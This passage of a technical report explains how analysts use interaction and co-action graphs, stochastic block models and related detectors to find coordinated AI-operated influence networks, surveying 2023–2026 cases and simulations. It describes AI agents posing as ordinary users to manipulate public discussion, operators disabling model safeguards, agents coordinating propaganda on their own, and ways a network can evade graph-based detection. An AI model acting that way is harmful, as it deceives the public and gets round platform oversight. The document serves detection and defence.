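# Detecting coordinated AI-operated account networks with stochastic block models, and what modularity-based clustering misses

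## AI-operated account networks and the graphs used to find them

An AI-operated account is a social media account on which an AI model posts and interacts, with or without human supervision. The model often works as an agent, meaning it can operate software and finish tasks by itself. A person or organisation that controls a network of these accounts can make a politician look popular, fill a journalist's replies with hostile comments, or repeat a claim until it passes for common opinion. Platforms, governments and university researchers look for these networks. One of their main methods is to represent the accounts as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and have an algorithm sort the points into groups.

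The usual algorithm, modularity maximisation, searches for groups whose members link mostly to one another. It therefore suits accounts that repost each other better than accounts that all reply to the same journalists and ignore one another. A stochastic block model (SBM), a random-graph model in which the chance of a link between two accounts depends only on their groups, can detect either pattern. How much this matters in practice depends on which pattern real networks follow.

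### What operators do with AI as of late 2026

The clearest reports of agents running accounts from start to finish date from September 2026. In a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. An open model can also run on its operator's own hardware, where no company can shut it down.

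*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated text of the investigation, reports that accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and gathered nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. Investigators judged the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to be state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. One of the companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its accounts responded to posts and comments about Israel's national elections and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

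Much of this comes from anonymous officials, and people with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude. The IntelEye case is firmer because the firm confirmed part of it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, though only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success by Sellek's account. He denied that the firm runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The two sides agree that agents ran many accounts and used them to comment on posts, but they disagree about the purpose and about where the accounts came from. A US official said that the agents had created them.

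X's August 2026 disclosure involves far more accounts but much less evidence of AI. X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American data centres and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) noted that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the accounts' reach, or what the other accounts were doing. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, looked for the 200 by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from X's own screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. Most posts were links, and some carried AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich. The cartoons are the only sign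 of AI in what Linvill found, and a person could have made them with an image generator and posted them through an ordinary script. The case therefore shows a large linked network but does not establish that AI operated it. It also shows that reply data can miss linked accounts, since nobody had replied to those 59 and Linvill found them through a shared hashtag.

OpenAI has a different kind of evidence, since it can read what operators ask its models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published on 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) recounts the details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The Iranian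 operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. People ran these accounts and used a chatbot as a writing aid. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were somewhat closer to automation, since their users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

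There is also evidence that agents remain unusual. In *More sophistication, less slop* (2026), the contractor Two Six Technologies estimated that Russia and China each had between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts active on X throughout 2024 to 2026, with no major rise, and that those accounts halved their volume of posts. The company thinks the operators probably use AI to write better posts, and that few of them have agents creating accounts. Its estimate covers one platform and two countries, so it is compatible with the Times investigation. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, but they define swarms narrowly, as systems that keep persistent identities, divide up their work and adapt as they go. They expect mixtures of people and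 AI to come first. As of December 2026, then, thousands of AI-operated accounts are a real possibility, but people probably still run most known inauthentic accounts. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether any of this changes opinions as an open question.

### Why analysts look at the relations between accounts

Detectors could find older bots by scoring each account on habits such as posting the same text repeatedly at a steady pace. Language models make many of these habits easy to avoid, because they can write a new text for every post and give each account its own style. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

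Research at the University of Southern California suggests that an operator does not need to write a script for the group. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a scenario in which a person sets a goal and tells a set of agents that they are a team. The agents then write their own posts, learn what works, copy their teammates' successful approaches and echo one another's content. Every post differs slightly, so a search for duplicates finds little, and each account looks plausible to a detector that reads one account at a time.

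Political views are also a poor guide to which accounts share an operator. The IntelEye accounts argued both for and against Netanyahu, so sorting accounts by view would have split one operator's network in two.

Some traces are harder to remove because they are the actions that make up the campaign. Accounts cannot flood a politician's threads without replying to that politician, or make a post look popular without engaging with it. Even if each reply reads like a person's, the pattern of who replies to whom across all the accounts may be one that independent people would rarely produce. An operator can blur this pattern by spreading the accounts over many targets or adding idle chatter, but both weaken the campaign.

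Relations between accounts are evidence that the accounts act together, but not that AI operates them, whichever algorithm is used. Paid staff following the same instructions could produce the same graph as a set of AI agents, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as server logs or the prompts that a model provider holds.

### Coordinated does not mean inauthentic

Coordination is also common in ordinary online activity. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2026) surveys 125 papers. It lists boycotts, protests and crisis messages from democratic institutions as examples of online coordination, and cites the Arab Spring as a notable case. A fan club that agrees to post one hashtag at eight in the evening is also coordinating, and doing so openly. In what follows, a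 coordinated group means accounts that someone runs or directs together, or that direct themselves together, towards a shared aim, whether or not they deceive anyone.

The platforms mix the two questions in different proportions. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, while acting against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. It gave a definition a few months later and revised it in 2019. Other companies chose other words and other tests, as the definitions that Mannocci and colleagues collected show when set side by side:

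| Platform and year | Term | What it covers | Does it require deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing | Yes |
| Facebook, 2019 | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Several accounts, pages, groups or events that act together to mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts at the centre | Yes |
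| Facebook, 2021 | Coordinated social harm | Mostly authentic users who organise to break the rules systematically and cause harm | No |
| Twitter, 2018 | Information operation | Manipulation that analysts can reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor | Not stated |
| Twitter, 2021 | Coordinated harmful activity | Groups, movements or campaigns whose joint activity causes harm on and off the platform | No |
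| Reddit, 2022 | Content manipulation | Spam, interference in communities, vote manipulation and other artificial promotion | Not stated |
| TikTok, 2023 | Covert influence operations | Networks that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and try to influence public discussion | Yes |

Mannocci and colleagues observe that practical and regulatory pressure shaped these definitions more than theory did. Critics of Facebook's early wording complained that it left out harmful coordination by real people, so later definitions put more emphasis on harm.

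A graph can settle only a small part of the list. It bears directly on "work together", which is a claim about relations. "Mislead", "fake" and "harm" need other evidence, such as who registered the account, whose photograph it uses, and what the replies did to the person who received them. Sellek's defence of IntelEye concerned the purpose of the work, which no pattern of replies could confirm or refute, though Facebook's 2019 wording contains no exception for research.

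According to the survey, coordination consists of actors, activities and goals, and the activities an analyst chooses to model directly affect how much coordination the analyst observes. In a graph, the analyst makes this choice by deciding what counts as an edge.

### A graph of six accounts

In an example with six accounts, A and B are friends, C and D are journalists, and E and F are amplifiers. Amplifiers reply to, repost or like other accounts, called their targets, to make the targets more visible or, as in this example, to crowd the targets' threads. Over one week, A and B replied to each other, B replied once to C, and E and F each replied to both C and D. There were no other interactions.

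Each account is a node, and an edge joins each pair that interacted. This gives six edges: A–B, B–C, C–E, C–F, D–E and D–F. A graph with an edge wherever one account reposted, replied to, mentioned or followed another is an interaction graph. Analysts also build co-action graphs, which join two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same link. E and F might be joined in a co-action graph even though they never interacted. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, so A has degree 1, C has degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. If the analyst weights edges, say by the number of replies, the degree is the sum of their weights.

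A group is any set of nodes that an analyst or algorithm puts together. The natural groups here are the friends, the journalists and the amplifiers. The two friends have one edge between them. If the six edges were placed at random while every account kept its degree, an average of about 0.4 edges would lie inside that pair. The friends are therefore an assortative group, which means they have more edges inside the group than expected by chance.

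The amplifiers have no edge between them, where chance would give about 0.7, but both link to C and D and to no other accounts. A group is non-assortative if it is defined by a shared pattern of links to other groups and has few or no internal links beyond chance. If it has fewer internal links than chance would give, as here, it is also disassortative, which is the extreme case. The same holds for the journalists, who never interacted with each other and received replies from the same two accounts. A non-assortative group can therefore consist of people who were on the receiving end, so the label alone is not grounds for suspicion.

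A block matrix puts all of this in one small table. It lists the number of edges within and between every pair of groups, which in an SBM go by the name of blocks:

| | Friends (A, B) | Journalists (C, D) | Amplifiers (E, F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friends** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Journalists** | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Amplifiers** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal entries count the edges inside each block, and the off-diagonal entries count the edges between blocks. Analysts often divide each count by the number of pairs that could have had an edge. All four possible pairs of a journalist and an amplifier have an edge, a rate of 1, but only one of the four possible pairs of a friend and a journalist does, a rate of 0.25.

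An assortative group stands out on the diagonal, but the amplifiers stand out only in the cell they share with the journalists. A method that rewards edges inside groups can use those four edges only by putting both ends of each edge in the same group. Here, the division of the six accounts with the highest modularity puts A and B in one group and C, D, E and F in the other, so the amplifiers are grouped with the journalists whose threads they were crowding.

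## How coordinated accounts connect: to each other or to their targets

Before building a graph, an analyst has to decide what a coordinated group would look like in it, which depends on whether the operator wants the accounts to promote their own posts or crowd other people's threads.

### Three patterns and their block matrices

Suppose one operator runs 50 of the 1,000 accounts an analyst is examining. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the chance that an edge connects two accounts, which is 1% for two ordinary accounts.

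In a reposting ring, the 50 accounts mostly promote each other:

| | Ring (50) | Others (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ring** | 20% | 1% |
| **Others** | 1% | 1% |

The ring has about 245 internal edges, compared with about 45 expected by chance, so it is strongly assortative. Even so, each member has about as many links to outsiders as to other members, because outsiders outnumber members 19 to 1.

Outward amplifiers engage a few chosen targets and ignore each other. Here there are ten targets, who are well known and so also hear from ordinary accounts:

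| | Amplifiers (50) | Targets (10) | Others (940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplifiers** | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| **Targets** | 40% | 1% | 5% |
| **Others** | 1% | 5% | 1% |

The amplifiers have about 12 edges among themselves, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The group is non-assortative, so modularity maximisation tends to miss it.

In a core and periphery, a few seeders publish the material and many amplifiers spread it. All of them belong to the operator:

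| | Seeders (5) | Amplifiers (45) | Others (950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeders** | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| **Amplifiers** | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| **Others** | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Whether these 50 accounts are assortative depends on how the analyst groups them. All 50 together have about 105 internal edges, compared with 23 expected by chance, so they are assortative as one group. The 45 amplifiers alone are not assortative, because they have about 10 internal edges when 14 would be expected by chance.

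The amplifiers' rows in the last two tables are almost the same. The cases differ in who controls the accounts the amplifiers connect to, which the edges do not show. If 45 amplifiers repost one politician, the politician may be a paying client, may know nothing about it, or may be an invented person whose account the operator also runs.

### The 2018 evidence that bots link to humans

The claim that automated accounts link outward predates AI agents. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman (2018), in *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, studied bots on Twitter, now X, in six sets of posts from 2015 to 2018. These covered the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, the leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, a US presidential debate, a Hungarian election and two periods of Black Lives Matter activity. People labelled about 300 accounts in each set and judged 19 to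 30 of them to be bots.

That was too few to compare reposting habits, so the researchers added labels from BotOrNot, a program that estimates the probability that an account is automated. They used a probability of 0.5 as the dividing line. For each account, they divided the number of times it reposted humans by the number of distinct humans it reposted, and did the same for bots. The averages were:

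| Dataset | Bots reposting humans | Bots reposting bots | Humans reposting humans | Humans reposting bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Black Lives Matter 2015 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| US election | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Macron leaks | 1.26 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| Hungarian election | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Black Lives Matter 2016 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

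Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman concluded that bots show heterophily, a tendency to interact with accounts unlike themselves. The first two columns are consistent with this, but the last two show nearly the same pattern in humans. In the Pizzagate data, bots scored 0.99 for humans and 0.18 for bots, while humans scored 0.98 and 0.12. The measure hardly separates bots from humans who repost. In all six datasets, bots also reposted bots at a higher rate than humans did, so they had a slight preference for one another compared with ordinary users.

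Another weakness of the measure is that it must count accounts that reposted no bots as zero. An account that reposted even one bot scores at least 1 for bots, so the average could not otherwise be as low as 0.18. At most 18% of the Pizzagate bots therefore reposted any bot. Much of this could reflect how rare bots are. They made up roughly a tenth of the accounts that people labelled, so an account that chose whom to repost at random would also pick few of them. However, BotOrNot makes mistakes, and every human it mislabels as a bot makes the two kinds of account look more alike than they are.

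### What the Ising-model detector measures

The researchers built a detector on this supposed preference. It uses the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. In that model, each particle has one of two states, and each pair of neighbours contributes an energy that depends on both states. In the detector, the particles are accounts, the states are "bot" and "human", and each repost contributes an energy. The probability of a full set of labels is proportional to e^(−E), where E is the total energy, so the most probable labelling is the one with the least energy.

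The energy of a repost is a weight multiplied by a factor. The factor is 0.4 if a bot reposts a human, 0.6 if a human reposts a human, 0.8 if a bot reposts a bot and 1 if a human reposts a bot. For most of the datasets, the weight is

w / (1 + e^(100/a + 100/b − 2)),

where w is the number of times the one account reposted the other, a is the number of reposts that the first account made in total, and b is the number that the second received. If a and b are both 100, the weight is half of w. If a falls to 10, it is about w/8,000. Only reposts by very active accounts of popular accounts make much difference.

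Trying every possible labelling of several hundred thousand accounts is out of the question. The researchers instead turned the task into a minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist:

1. They made a second graph with two extra nodes, a source and a sink, and joined every account to both.
2. They set the edge weights so that the cost of separating the source from the sink equals the energy of one particular labelling. If the cut removes an account's edge to the source, the account is human. If it removes the edge to the sink, the account is a bot.
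3. They computed the cheapest cut and read off the labels.

This works only if the factors for two ends with the same label (0.6 and 0.8) add up to no more than the factors for two ends with different labels (0.4 and 1). Because both sums are 1.4, every factor can be written as 0.6, minus 0.2 if the reposting account is a bot, plus 0.4 if the account it reposts is a bot. Labelling an account a bot therefore lowers the total being minimised by 0.2 for each weighted repost it made and raises it by 0.4 for each one it received, whatever labels its neighbours have. The minimum cut flags exactly those accounts that made more than twice as many weighted reposts as they received.

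The detector therefore labels each account individually, using the graph to count reposts. It does not look for groups, and a bot's label does not depend on whether the accounts it reposts are also bots. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018), the longer version of the work, later published in *Operations Research*, describes the flagged accounts in much the same way, as users who repost others often and receive no reposts themselves. Its slightly different factors also have equal sums, so the same argument applies.

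The detector classified accounts well. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random bot above a random human, was between 0.67 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. It beat BotOrNot on five of the six datasets, all except Black Lives Matter 2015. At a false positive rate near 5%, it caught more than 60% of the bots, while BotOrNot caught fewer than 20%.

The test favoured the rule in several ways, though. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues asked labellers to consider how much each account reposted relative to its own posts, which is close to what the detector measures. They drew half of the sample from the accounts reposted by the most users, which are easy to recognise as human by the same rule. They also added one to two thousand verified accounts to each dataset as known humans. The results support the idea that very active reposters without an audience are often bots,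 but they provide little evidence about whether coordinated bots avoid each other. The researchers acknowledge that bots that wrote their own posts and reposted one another would look human to the detector.

### Networks whose accounts engage each other

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's refusals, and found it in posts by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand. Most seemed to belong to people sharing chatbot output, but some of the bot-like ones linked to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news, which is unrelated to the news outlet with a similar address. They then collected every account that had linked to any of the three sites and named the resulting 1,140 accounts the fox8 botnet. These accounts promoted cryptocurrency content, used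 stolen selfies and apparently had ChatGPT write posts and replies.

The fox8 botnet was assortative. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, which suggests that software had arranged the follows. Random Twitter users hardly ever reply to each other, so Yang and Menczer compared the botnet's replies with those among 7,972 other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase and so shared an interest in AI. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, about 12 times the 0.016% in the comparison group. Reposts showed a similar pattern. The way the researchers selected the accounts does not explain the density, because they found them through shared websites, not through links with each other.

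The accounts also followed, liked, reposted and replied to outsiders. A 0.2% chance of a link to each of 1,139 possible partners comes to two or three other bots per account. The average account had about 150 posts, and 36% of them, very roughly 50, were replies. Unless the bots repeatedly answered the same few other bots, most of their replies went outside the network. The ring in the invented example also has an internal rate far above chance and many links to outsiders.

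One of the accounts that fox8 engaged with most was the official account of globaleconomics.news, another of the three websites. Bots filled its replies, reposts and likes. Yang and Menczer treated it as outside the botnet, but an analyst who counted it as part of the operation would see a seeder with its amplifiers, so the same data can support two of the three patterns.

Fox8 is a single botnet whose operator was careless enough to publish the language model's refusals, so it may not be typical. Looking at accounts one at a time would not have exposed it, because Botometer rated nearly all of the bots as human-like.

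Simulated agents have linked to each other even more strongly. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, placed 50 agents on a simulated platform similar to X, all running on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. The researchers varied what the campaign agents knew and ran each version three times for 50 rounds:

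| | Agents know only the goal | Agents also know their teammates | Agents also agree a strategy every five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density of links within the team | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity within the team | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts, so if agents had no preference, about 18% of their reposts would have been of teammates' posts. The share was 82% even among agents that did not know who their teammates were.

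The task explains part of this. At the start, only teammates' posts could contain the hashtag, so an agent trying to spread it by reposting could only repost teammates. The agents also came across each other easily in a network of 50 accounts, which they might not do among millions of users. The rise from 82% to 96% in the second version may also reflect more than awareness of the team. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but in their appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding explicit instructions to coordinate.

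Comments went outside the team much more often than reposts did. In the first version, more than half of the comments went to ordinary users. The team would have looked nearly closed to an analyst with only repost data, and much more open to one with only comment data.

### Fraud rings and fake friends

Long before AI agents existed, researchers found groups outside social media that avoid internal links. *NetProbe* (Pandit, Chau and colleagues, 2007) examined fraud on the auction site eBay, where users rate each other after a sale. A fraudster needs good ratings before cheating anyone. Fake accounts could get them most simply by trading with each other, but once one of them cheated someone, the site could easily find and close the rest.

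The fraudsters instead divided their accounts into two kinds. Fraud accounts carried out the eventual swindle, and accomplice accounts traded with them to raise their ratings. Accomplices also traded honestly with ordinary users, so they looked legitimate and stayed active to help with the next fraud. Together the two kinds form a near-bipartite core, in which almost every edge connects a fraud account to an accomplice.

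NetProbe, the detection system that the researchers built, encodes this in a table. Given the type of one account, it lists the probable type of an account that traded with it:

| Type of one account | The other is a fraud account | The other is an accomplice | The other is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| **Accomplice** | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| **Honest** | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

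The table is much like a block matrix, except that each row adds up to 100% and the researchers chose the numbers, whereas a block model estimates them from the graph. NetProbe keeps the table fixed. It starts with every account's type undecided, then repeatedly updates each account's probable type from those of its trading partners until the estimates settle.

On artificial graphs, the system found almost all the cores that the researchers had planted, and more than 90% of the accounts it flagged belonged to one. This test shows that the method finds the pattern when it is present, but doesn't measure how often real fraudsters follow it. On real data from about 66,000 eBay users, the system correctly flagged all ten fraudsters whom the researchers had confirmed by other means. The researchers did not fully check for false alarms. As a rough substitute, they compared the share of negative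 ratings among each user's last 20, which was 2.6% for flagged fraud accounts, 1.6% for honest users and 0.8% for accomplices. The low figure for accomplices fits their role, and a detector based on reputation would have rated them above honest users.

The fraudster controls both halves of an eBay core, so the case is more like seeders and amplifiers than accounts that crowd a stranger's threads. Fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren come closer to linking only to accounts outside their own network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) used records of 667,723 fake accounts that the company had identified, most of which existed to spread advertising. More than 70% of the fake accounts had no friendship link to any other fake account.

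The largest connected cluster of fakes contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links between them and 9.8 million to real users. The links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Among 1,000 accounts from the cluster, these links appeared at random points in the order in which each account added friends, whereas an operator who wanted the accounts to support each other would probably have linked them before approaching strangers. The researchers traced the links to the operators' software, which searched for popular users to befriend and sometimes found other fakes.

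Detectors at the time assumed that fake accounts have more links to each other than to real users, and none of the clusters met that condition. Modularity requires only more internal links than chance would produce, which the largest cluster easily has. Its 134,941 internal links would match chance only if Renren's 120 million users averaged about three friends each. Whether a group counts as inward-looking can therefore depend on the condition used.

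Accounts that link outward don't necessarily share targets. The largest cluster, with 63,541 accounts, had 9.8 million outward links to 6.5 million people, or about 1.5 links per person, so its members mostly befriended different people. The second largest had only 631 accounts, but its million outward links reached just 21,014 people, about 50 per person. A block model could use that shared audience to group the 631 accounts, but it would find much less overlap to use in the largest cluster.

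### Real AI-operated networks since 2024

Few published studies measure who links to whom in real AI-operated networks, partly because the data is hard to get. The clearest case is still fox8, from 2023. Menczer recounts in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* that his team searched for fox8 before X ended free access to its data for academics.

The available evidence is mostly descriptive and leans towards outward amplifiers. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write replies under real users' posts about US federal elections. The accounts posed as conservatives and targeted Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than a hundred accounts for paying clients.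 Its operator used the company's model, Claude, to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts. The Iranian accounts that tagged journalists and IntelEye's comments on Israeli election posts are similar. These descriptions show that the accounts engaged outsiders, but not how often they also engaged each other. Someone who saw only fox8's replies to strangers could have described that network the same way.

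Open platforms for AI agents provide better numbers, though their agents are not running a covert campaign for one operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that only 1.09% of 68,207 links between agents on Moltbook ran both ways, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. A link meant that one agent had commented on another's post, and the agents commented on whatever appeared in their feeds without seeking out particular partners. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that on Chirper, another network of AI agents, 42.8% of follows were mutual, about the same as among people. The platforms differ in many ways, but the kind of link an analyst collects may matter as much as whether AI runs the accounts, because a follow is a lasting tie and a comment is a single response to a post.

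## Building the graph from reposts, replies and shared content

A platform records who reposted, replied to or linked to what, and when. To turn these records into a graph, an analyst has to decide which actions count as edges, whether edges have a direction, how much each one weighs, how close in time two actions must be to create an edge, and how active an account must be to be included. Depending on these choices, the same accounts can form a tight cluster or have no edges between them.

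### Three graphs from the same replies

In the earlier six-account example, amplifiers E and F both replied to journalists C and D, but the interaction graph has no edge between E and F.

The replies in that example also fit a two-sided graph, which mathematicians call bipartite. It has accounts on one side and items on the other, and every edge joins an account to an item. Here the items are the accounts that received the replies:

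| Account | Items (accounts it replied to) |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A, C |
| E | C, D |
| F | C, D |

Items could also be posts, web links, hashtags, images or half-hour periods. The choice matters even for replies. If the items were posts, E and F would share no items unless they had replied to the same posts by C and D.

Projecting the two-sided graph onto the accounts produces the co-action graph. Projection removes the items and joins any two accounts that had an item in common, often with a weight equal to the number they shared:

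| Pair | Shared items | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| E–F | C, D | 2 |
| B–E | C | 1 |
| B–F | C | 1 |

The strongest edge now connects the amplifiers. The friends A and B no longer share an edge, because they replied to each other and not to the same person, and the journalists have dropped out because they replied to nobody. B has an edge to each amplifier because of one reply to a journalist.

The edges of a co-action graph have no direction, but the analyst still chooses which side to project onto. Linking accounts that received replies from the same people would make the edge between C and D, the targets, the strongest. Direction also helps in the interaction graph, where E has sent two replies and received none, while D has received two and sent none. Without direction, E and D look alike because each has two edges.

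### One group, assortative or not

Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts that never reply to each other, and each replies to 10 targets picked at random from the same list of 20. In the interaction graph, the accounts have 1,000 edges to the targets and none among themselves, so the group is disassortative.

In the co-action graph, two of these accounts share 10 × 10/20 = 5 targets on average. The chance that a pair shares none is 1 in 184,756, so practically all 4,950 pairs have an edge. About 99% of the edges remain even if the analyst requires at least three shared targets. The group therefore forms a near-complete cluster, which modularity maximisation can find.

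If the list has 2,000 targets instead, two accounts share 0.05 targets on average. About 5% of pairs share any target, and only about five pairs share two or more. Ordinary users with similar interests can overlap that much, so the group no longer stands out as a cluster.

Spreading replies across more targets helps hide the accounts, but it also makes it harder for the operator to crowd any target's threads. With 20 targets, each gets replies from about 50 of the accounts, while with 2,000, about 60% of the targets get no replies from them.

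The co-action graph can produce false positives, because a hundred genuine readers who regularly reply to the same 20 journalists would form the same kind of cluster as a coordinated network.

### The four steps of the usual pipeline

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the recipe that many later studies follow. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. The recipe has four steps:

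1. Form a conjecture about what the group does and choose a trace of it, such as shared links if the accounts might be promoting a website. Drop accounts that show too little of the trace to judge.
2. Build the two-sided graph of accounts and traces.
3. Project it onto the accounts, weight each edge by the similarity of the two accounts, and remove weak edges if ordinary users could have produced them.
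4. Find groups in what remains.

For the last step, the researchers mostly used connected components, which are sets of accounts joined by some chain of edges. They applied the recipe to five sets of Twitter data:

| Case | Trace | Minimum activity | Edge weight | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts swapping names | Account names used | 10 records | Number of shared names | All |
| Hong Kong protests | Images, matched by colour | 5 posts with images | Share of images in common | Top 1% |
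| 2018 US midterm elections | A day's hashtags, in order | 5 posts and 5 hashtags a day | Same sequence or not | All |
| White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group | Reposted posts | 10 reposts | Similarity, discounting popular posts | Top 0.5% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Half-hour periods of posting | 8 posts | Similarity, discounting busy periods | Top 0.5% |

The researchers kept every edge when the shared trace was suspicious in itself, such as two accounts having used the same name, but kept 1% or less of the edges when ordinary users could easily share the trace.

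The study of the midterm elections used hashtags partly because an operator could paraphrase posts with a language model such as GPT-2, but the paraphrases would probably carry the same hashtags. On the day it illustrates, the largest group consisted of 404 accounts posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at Donald Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Those accounts were coordinated, but the hashtags do not show whether their owners genuinely supported gun control.

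### Which actions to count

Studies of coordination use reposts more than any other action, according to the survey by Mannocci and colleagues. This is a problem for analysts looking for accounts that crowd other people's threads with replies, which seem to follow a different pattern from reposts.

*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compares five co-action graphs built from 11 million posts about the 2019 UK general election, one each for reposts, replies, mentions, hashtags and links. About 71% of the account pairs connected in the repost graph were also connected in the mention graph. The reply graph had the least in common with the others, both in its accounts and in the groups found in it. Replies also stood out in a second dataset, which covered a Russian operation.

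Combining the graphs also requires choosing how many kinds of shared action should link two accounts. Linking British accounts that shared any of the five kinds produced a graph of 39,646 accounts, while requiring all five left 257. The same strict rule left six of 6,921 accounts in the Russian data, so it would miss an operation that specialises in replies.

A graph can keep a separate layer for each kind of action and let one group extend across several layers. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 26 labelled datasets of past operations, ranking 20 methods by how well each produced large groups consisting mostly of coordinated accounts. The paper's four-layer method had the best average rank, 3.1. A much simpler method, which joins accounts that mention the same people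 within a short window, ranked 3.4 and came first on the average of all six of the paper's measures. Counting shared reposts came last. Mentions are the closest of these traces to a shared set of targets, so the result suggests that shared targets are quite useful for detecting coordination. However, mentions can also be friendly, and accounts that promote the same politician would score just as well.

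### Weights and time windows

If every shared item counts equally, popular items dominate the graph. A post with 1,000 reposters creates an edge between each of their 499,500 pairs, forming a dense cluster whether or not anyone coordinated. In the British election data, the unfiltered mention graph had 61,177 accounts and 1.15 billion edges, more than 60% of all possible pairs. The researchers cut it to 1.3 million edges, first by requiring at least 48 shared mentions and then by dropping edges below the median weight. They chose 48 partly to keep the number of accounts manageable for computation, so it does not mark the level at which sharing becomes suspicious.

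The common remedy, TF-IDF, comes from document search. It multiplies the number of times an account used an item by a factor that shrinks as the item becomes more popular. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, the factor is

ln(1 + N/n),

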